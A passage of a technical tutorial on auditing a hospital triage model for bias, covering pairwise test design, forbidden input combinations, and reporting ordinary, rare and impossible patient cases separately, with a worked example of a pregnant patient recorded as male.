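The minimum is seven tests. Four cover ages 8 and 75 with each sex, two cover a pregnant patient of each sex, who must be 30, and one covers a 30-year-old who is not pregnant.

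Rules that forbid some pairs of inputs can together rule out a pair that no rule mentions. If the rules exclude pregnant 75-year-olds, and the auditor adds contractions as a complaint allowed only for pregnant patients, then a 75-year-old can't have contractions either. A program that builds the tests has to derive these implied exclusions, or it will search for a test that cannot exist.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by more as attributes are added, and the reduction grows quickly, but it can miss faults that depend on three values. None of the seven tests describes a pregnant man in severe pain, which was Sam's situation. An auditor worried about such patients can require every allowed triple, which takes more tests, or add Sam's case by hand. The seven tests are also a poor basis for estimating effects because they are not balanced. For example, both patients in severe pain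 who walked in are aged 8 or 75.

Forbidden pairs can go into a separate set of tests, each containing only one contradiction. If a model rejects a record of a pregnant 75-year-old whose diastolic blood pressure is above her systolic pressure, the auditor can't tell which contradiction caused the rejection, or whether the model would accept a record with only one of them.

### Separate results for the triage grid

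The auditor should label the cells before querying the model, so that inconvenient results don't influence which cells are called impossible. For the triage grid, the auditor could take the age limits from Limoncella and colleagues, who counted pregnancies only in people aged 12 to 55. Under those limits, cells 4, 6, 10 and 12, which describe pregnant patients aged 8 or 75, are impossible. Cell 11, the pregnant man of 30, is rare, and the other seven cells are ordinary.

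The next step is to estimate each effect separately for the three labels. A comparison between two cells takes the label of the less plausible cell, so comparing the pregnant woman of 30 with the pregnant man of 30 counts as rare. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Effect of pregnancy | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +50 | 0 |
| Rare | +80 | −30 |
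| Impossible | +60 | 0 |
| All, with equal weights | +62 | −5 |

A standard factorial audit would report the last row. The 5-point difference between the sexes in that row comes from the pregnant 30-year-olds, as shown earlier. Pooling can also hide unfairness when a model treats artificial cases more fairly than real ones, as in work by Slack and others that Mase and colleagues cite. Reporting the cases in separate rows makes this easier to notice.

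If the model returns only a label that varies from run to run, some differences between the rows could be due to chance. With 100 runs per cell, the effect of pregnancy is 30 points larger in the rare comparison than in the ordinary one (95% confidence interval 16 to 44 points). Age cannot explain this difference because both comparisons involve 30-year-olds. The model evidently responds to pregnancy differently when the recorded sex is male.

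The impossible comparisons exceed the ordinary one by 10 points, with an interval of −2 to 22. The interval includes differences large enough to matter, so the auditor cannot conclude that the model treats impossible and ordinary patients alike. With 1,000 runs per cell, the interval would narrow to roughly 6 to 14 points. Even then, the auditor could not tell whether the contradiction or age itself caused the difference, since the impossible patients are 8 or 75 years old and the ordinary pregnant patient is 30.

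A clinician could dispute the label of cell 4, the pregnant 8-year-old girl. If the auditor moves it to the rare group, the effect of pregnancy becomes 75 points for rare comparisons and 57 for impossible ones. The main finding about the pregnant man is the same either way.

That finding barely affects the model's average behaviour. If one in every 1,000 pregnant patients has a record marked male, a rate within the range in the European data, cell 11 holds 0.005% of the hospital's patients. Including them raises the share of patients marked urgent by only about 0.003 percentage points. An auditor who cares only about the average could leave them out, but the result matters a great deal to those patients.

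An auditor who calls the cell rare also has a standard for judging the output. A pregnant man needs much the same urgent care as a pregnant woman with the same symptoms, for whom the model returns 0.6. Its output of 0.9 for him probably wastes some staff time. An output of 0.1, the same as for a man who isn't pregnant, would be far more dangerous, because it would mean his pregnancy had no effect on the output.

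The impossible cells have no such patient to compare with, so they belong in a separate report of stress tests, which examine how the model handles faulty records. The report should describe what the model did with each contradiction and, if anyone has measured it, how often similar faults occur in real data. In the English records, up to 0.5 per 1,000 women aged 70 and over had a recent pregnancy or birth code. If such a code made the triage software list a 75-year-old woman with a sore knee as pregnant, the model would mark her as urgent with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4. The hospital could reduce this risk by having the software ask staff to check the record before the model scores it. Stroumsa and colleagues recommend a similar flag for patients who don't fit the usual categories, so that staff ask further questions. The same prompt could help both the woman with the sore knee and a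 patient like Sam, provided staff can confirm an unusual record as well as correct a wrong one.
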